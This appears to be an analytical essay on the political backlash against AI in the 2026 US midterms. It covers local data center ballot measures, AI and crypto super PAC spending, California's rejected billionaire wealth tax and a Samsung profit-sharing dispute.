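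On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the side opposed to data centers won 40 of them, according to the elections website Ballotpedia. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) breaks down all 41 measures by type.

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Passed |
| Partial ban, such as on large data centers only | 12 | Passed |
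| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Failed |
| Permission for a particular site or project | 6 | Failed |
| Extra review of large developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Failed |

Other outlets gave different totals. Tom's Hardware reported 45 measures in *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, and Mahoney (2026) reported nearly 40 in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Ballotpedia's count is the most useful because it lists what each measure did.

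The count of 40 wins out of 41 is accurate, but it is weaker evidence of national opinion than it sounds. Nine of the measures were non-binding, which leaves 31 wins out of 32 binding measures. Ohio held 21 of the 41, including four in the city of Wilmington. The places that voted were also not a random sample, since people organize petitions where they are angry and expect to win. According to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), 31 of the 38 measures on Ballotpedia's list in September had qualified through citizen petitions.

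Two other results suggest that selection does not explain everything. All thirteen measures that asked voters to support or permit data centers failed. Mahoney reports that 77 percent of voters on the local measures opposed data centers. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an NBC News exit poll in which 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community. So the towns that voted may not have been much more hostile than the rest of the country.

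Harwood's residents voted 325 to 105 against requiring an independent technical review and a public hearing before the city approved large projects. The mayor argued that a small city could not afford this. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, presented Harwood as the one town that voted in favor of data centers, but the measure covered large projects of any kind. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, points out that it would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data center already going ahead there.

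By mid-November, voters had decided 47 data center measures in 2026, and 46 of the results limited development (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). On December 1, Clarksville, Arkansas, added two exceptions by approving up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*), which made the tally 46 of 49. In both Harwood and Clarksville, a data center was already on its way and the vote could not directly stop it. People may oppose a data center most strongly while they can still prevent it, and afterward prefer to get what benefits they can from it.

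In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, residents recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it. Being removed from office is worse for politicians than losing an advisory vote, and officials elsewhere have probably noticed.

None of these ballots recorded voters' reasons. An organizer in northern Florida told Mahoney that utility bills and data centers came up at almost every door. The votes are strong evidence that many towns do not want data centers, but they reveal little about whom residents hold responsible for the economy.

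### Campaign advertising

Candidates for higher office took up the issue too. The Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements on what it calls tech accountability in 136 races: 100 for the House, 17 for the Senate and 19 for governor. It says Democrats and their allies ran only two advertisements mentioning "Big Tech" from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight is a campaign group, and its report urges Democrats to keep running against the industry.

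The comparison exaggerates the increase. It compares a number of races with a number of advertisements, and it seems to use a broader definition for 2026. The search for that year covered "data center", "surveillance", "online safety" and "kids online" as well as "Big Tech". An advertisement about protecting children on social media would count, although politicians have made such promises for years. But the group's tools missed streaming television and some local stations, so it probably overlooked some races. A rise from almost nothing to a common campaign theme is believable, but these figures don't support a 68-fold increase.

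Democrats ran 125 of the campaigns that used the theme, and Republicans ran 28. The most common messages linked technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Mary Peltola, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Alaska, said Big Tech's data centers were driving up bills. David Crowley, a Democratic candidate for governor of Wisconsin, called to "make them pay".

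These advertisements fit the scapegoat argument fairly closely. Politicians gain by blaming an unpopular target for high living costs, most of which have other causes. But many of the advertisements also attacked Republicans for giving technology companies tax breaks and taking their donations, so they blamed tax policy and elected officials too.

Tech Oversight argues that more than 120 Democratic campaigns must have found that this message worked, because campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them. Many probably did test it, but campaigns also copy one another and take advice from the same party committees. By some estimates, the advertisements cost $60 million in total, less than crypto super PACs spent on one Senate race in Ohio.

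### Who paid for the super PACs

Two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, provided most of the AI super PAC money. Leading the Future favors light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

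Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the company also gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of it go toward elections. Such a condition has limited effect, because money for a group's other work can free other donors' money for campaigns. Either way, the election was not simply a contest between the AI industry and its critics.

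The networks' most expensive fight was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, and it showed how divided the industry was. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and was not an opponent of regulation.

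Crypto companies and investors had their own super PACs. The largest was Fairshake, whose backers include Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase. Elon Musk gave more than all of these groups combined. Curi (2026) reported in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that he contributed more than $400 million, making him by far the biggest donor of the midterms.

### How their candidates did

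White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that AI and crypto groups together spent about $250 million, and that most of the races they entered were in safe seats. White tracked $133.8 million of their spending in primaries and $112 million in the general election. In the primaries, they achieved their aim in 80 of 88 seats, according to White's *Election results*.

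This success rate is weak evidence of their influence. White describes a strategy of giving modest sums to near-certain winners, which buys or rewards loyalty and improves the group's record. A super PAC that supports 50 candidates who cannot lose and ten in close races could lose all ten close races and still advertise that 83 percent of its candidates won.

The groups did poorly in competitive races. They spent money in sixteen, and by the morning after the election, news organizations had called nine against the groups' side and three for it, with four still undecided. About $74 million of the $92.4 million the groups spent on these races went to losing campaigns.

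Most of that loss concerned crypto rather than AI. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million against Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio, who won. Excluding Ohio, the losing campaigns received about $10 million. Trapnell (2026) reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that Brown ran against data centers and called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers". But the crypto groups spent the money to elect a supporter of crypto, so the result does not show what spending on AI policy can achieve.

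AI groups largely avoided competitive general elections. They spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, but by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge takes this as a sign that they had realized how unpopular AI was. Another possible reason is that a safe seat's primary usually decides who represents it, so money has more effect there. Curi found that the groups' television and digital advertisements mostly did not mention AI, which also suggests that they thought their position was unpopular.

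Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, more than they spent on any other competitive general election. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### A general swing to the Democrats

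Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with contributing to their victories. Several winners had campaigned on the issue. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after calling for a moratorium on data centers and blaming him for how fast companies were building them. In the NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

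That figure probably overstates the issue's importance. A voter can call ten things major factors, and someone who has just heard AI mentioned is unlikely to dismiss it. AI was rising but still ranked low among voters' concerns in Blue Rose Research's spring polling, which suggests it played a much smaller role. The exit poll also does not show which party these voters chose.

Party affiliation explains most of the losses of industry-backed candidates. In all nine competitive races that the AI and crypto groups clearly lost, a Democrat beat the Republican they supported. Their two clear wins were in Nebraska, where a Republican senator defeated an independent, and in Colorado, where a Democrat with support from the pro-regulation side defeated a Republican. Democrats had a very good night, and one could have predicted nearly all of these results from that alone.

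Republicans whom Public First supported also tended to lose. If voters had been punishing candidates for taking money from opponents of AI regulation, those Republicans should have done better than the ones Leading the Future supported. Most voters probably did not know which network had paid for an advertisement, especially when it did not mention AI.

The swing also extended to state legislatures. By November 5 Democrats had gained a net 262 seats, and Republicans had not increased their numbers in any chamber, Bonatesta reported. Democrats gained 308 seats in 2018, the previous midterm election with Trump in the White House, when chatbots were not a factor. One would therefore expect a large Democratic gain when Trump is president and people are unhappy, even without a backlash against AI.

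AI may still have affected the results. To estimate by how much, researchers would have to compare Democrats who campaigned against technology companies with similar Democrats who did not. If the first group improved on the party's previous result by seven points and the second by six, AI might have added one point. The comparison will be difficult because Democrats used the theme in 74 percent of the districts they were trying hardest to take from Republicans, and the candidates who left it out may have had different voters. Until then, it is reasonable to think that anger at data centers helped some Democrats, and perhaps decided a few close races, in an election the party would have won anyway.

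### Proposition 40

On the same day, California voters rejected Proposition 40, which would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on the wealth of the state's billionaires. A founder worth $100 billion would have owed $5 billion. Voters also passed a measure that makes such taxes harder to introduce.

A union of health care workers proposed the tax and wanted most of the money to go to health care. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, opposed it. Technology billionaires began spending against it long before the vote. Peter Thiel gave $3 million to a business group in December 2025, and Sergey Brin soon gave $20 million to a new organization opposing the tax, which would have cost him many times that amount.

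Spending is one explanation for the result. Wealthy opponents could pay to reach every voter in the state, and a wealth tax is complicated enough for advertising to raise doubts about it. But heavy spending does not always win such contests, as the crypto groups found in Ohio.

Voters may also have feared that the tax would eventually cost them money, because California depends heavily on income tax from its richest residents. Suppose a founder pays the state $5 billion under the new tax, then moves to Florida and stops paying $300 million a year in income tax. The state would be ahead for more than sixteen years. But if he leaves before the tax can apply to him, or if other people start their companies elsewhere, the state could lose money from the start. Voters could not know which would happen, so even someone who thinks billionaires are too rich might have opposed the tax.

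Other voters may have accepted the principle but disliked this version. The tax would have applied to heirs and film producers as well as AI founders, and little of the money would have gone to people whom AI might displace. Blue Rose Research had found that people were more willing to tax AI companies than large fortunes when the money was for workers who lose their jobs to AI. The passage of the second measure is some evidence against this explanation, because voters who objected only to the details of Proposition 40 had no reason to make future wealth taxes harder. Some of them may have followed one campaign's advice on both measures.

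Fortune reported that Silicon Valley voted against the tax, while Los Angeles and San Francisco voted for it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so living near AI companies did not by itself make people protective of the fortunes those companies create. Owning shares in technology companies may have done so in Silicon Valley.

### Blocking buildings but not taxing fortunes

A supporter of the scapegoat argument could take these results as confirmation, because voters opposed data centers, which they could see and influence, rather than the concentration of wealth. The Luddites' attacks on machines fit the same pattern.

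However, the two sets of voters were mostly different people. Nearly all of the data center measures were in small cities and towns outside California, many in Ohio. The only two California cities on Montminy's list, Alhambra and Monterey Park, both rejected data centers. Both are just outside Los Angeles, where voters favored the billionaire tax. These few results can't show how individuals voted, but they don't suggest that people who oppose data centers want to protect billionaires.

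The questions also differed. A town that bans data centers gives up tax revenue it does not yet have and avoids problems its residents can easily imagine. Republicans and Democrats can support the ban for different reasons, without any theory of inequality. A wealth tax divides the parties, its effects are uncertain, and the people who would pay it can afford to fight it. A voter could sensibly support the ban and oppose the tax.

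Still, the defeat of Proposition 40 is evidence that anger at technology fortunes is not overwhelming. The measure failed in one of the most Democratic states, in an excellent year for Democrats, when trust in large technology companies was at its lowest in Gallup's series. Opponents of data centers won with far less effort. If resentment of founders' wealth were the main force behind the backlash, California should have been one of the easiest places to pass a tax on that wealth.

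### The Samsung dispute

Axios reported in May 2026 that workers at Samsung Electronics in South Korea had demanded a larger share of the company's profits from the AI boom and threatened to strike. They were not trying to stop AI. Data centers' demand for memory chips had raised Samsung's profits enormously and pushed its market value above $1 trillion. Its rival SK Hynix had already offered its own workers a better profit-sharing deal, which Samsung's workers could cite in support of their demand.

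After the two sides reached an agreement, Samsung's shares rose along with the whole South Korean stock market, which suggests that investors feared a strike more than the cost of sharing profits. Samsung's revenue equaled more than 12 percent of South Korea's GDP in 2025. That figure overstates the company's share of the economy, because revenue includes the cost of supplies, which GDP counts only once, but a long strike would clearly have done serious damage.

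Everyone in the dispute knew where the profits came from and who was asking for them, so it involved little of the guesswork about causes that makes blame for inequality hard to assess. The workers also had a union and could stop production. Few Americans who worry about AI are in that position. A customer service agent whose employer buys a chatbot cannot demand a share of the chatbot maker's profits, and Axios noted that American workers without a union are often at the mercy of their bosses.

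This kind of bargaining also does little for anyone outside the company. If Samsung's engineers receive large bonuses while wages elsewhere in South Korea stay the same, workers as a group get more of the gains from AI, but the gap between Samsung's employees and other workers grows.
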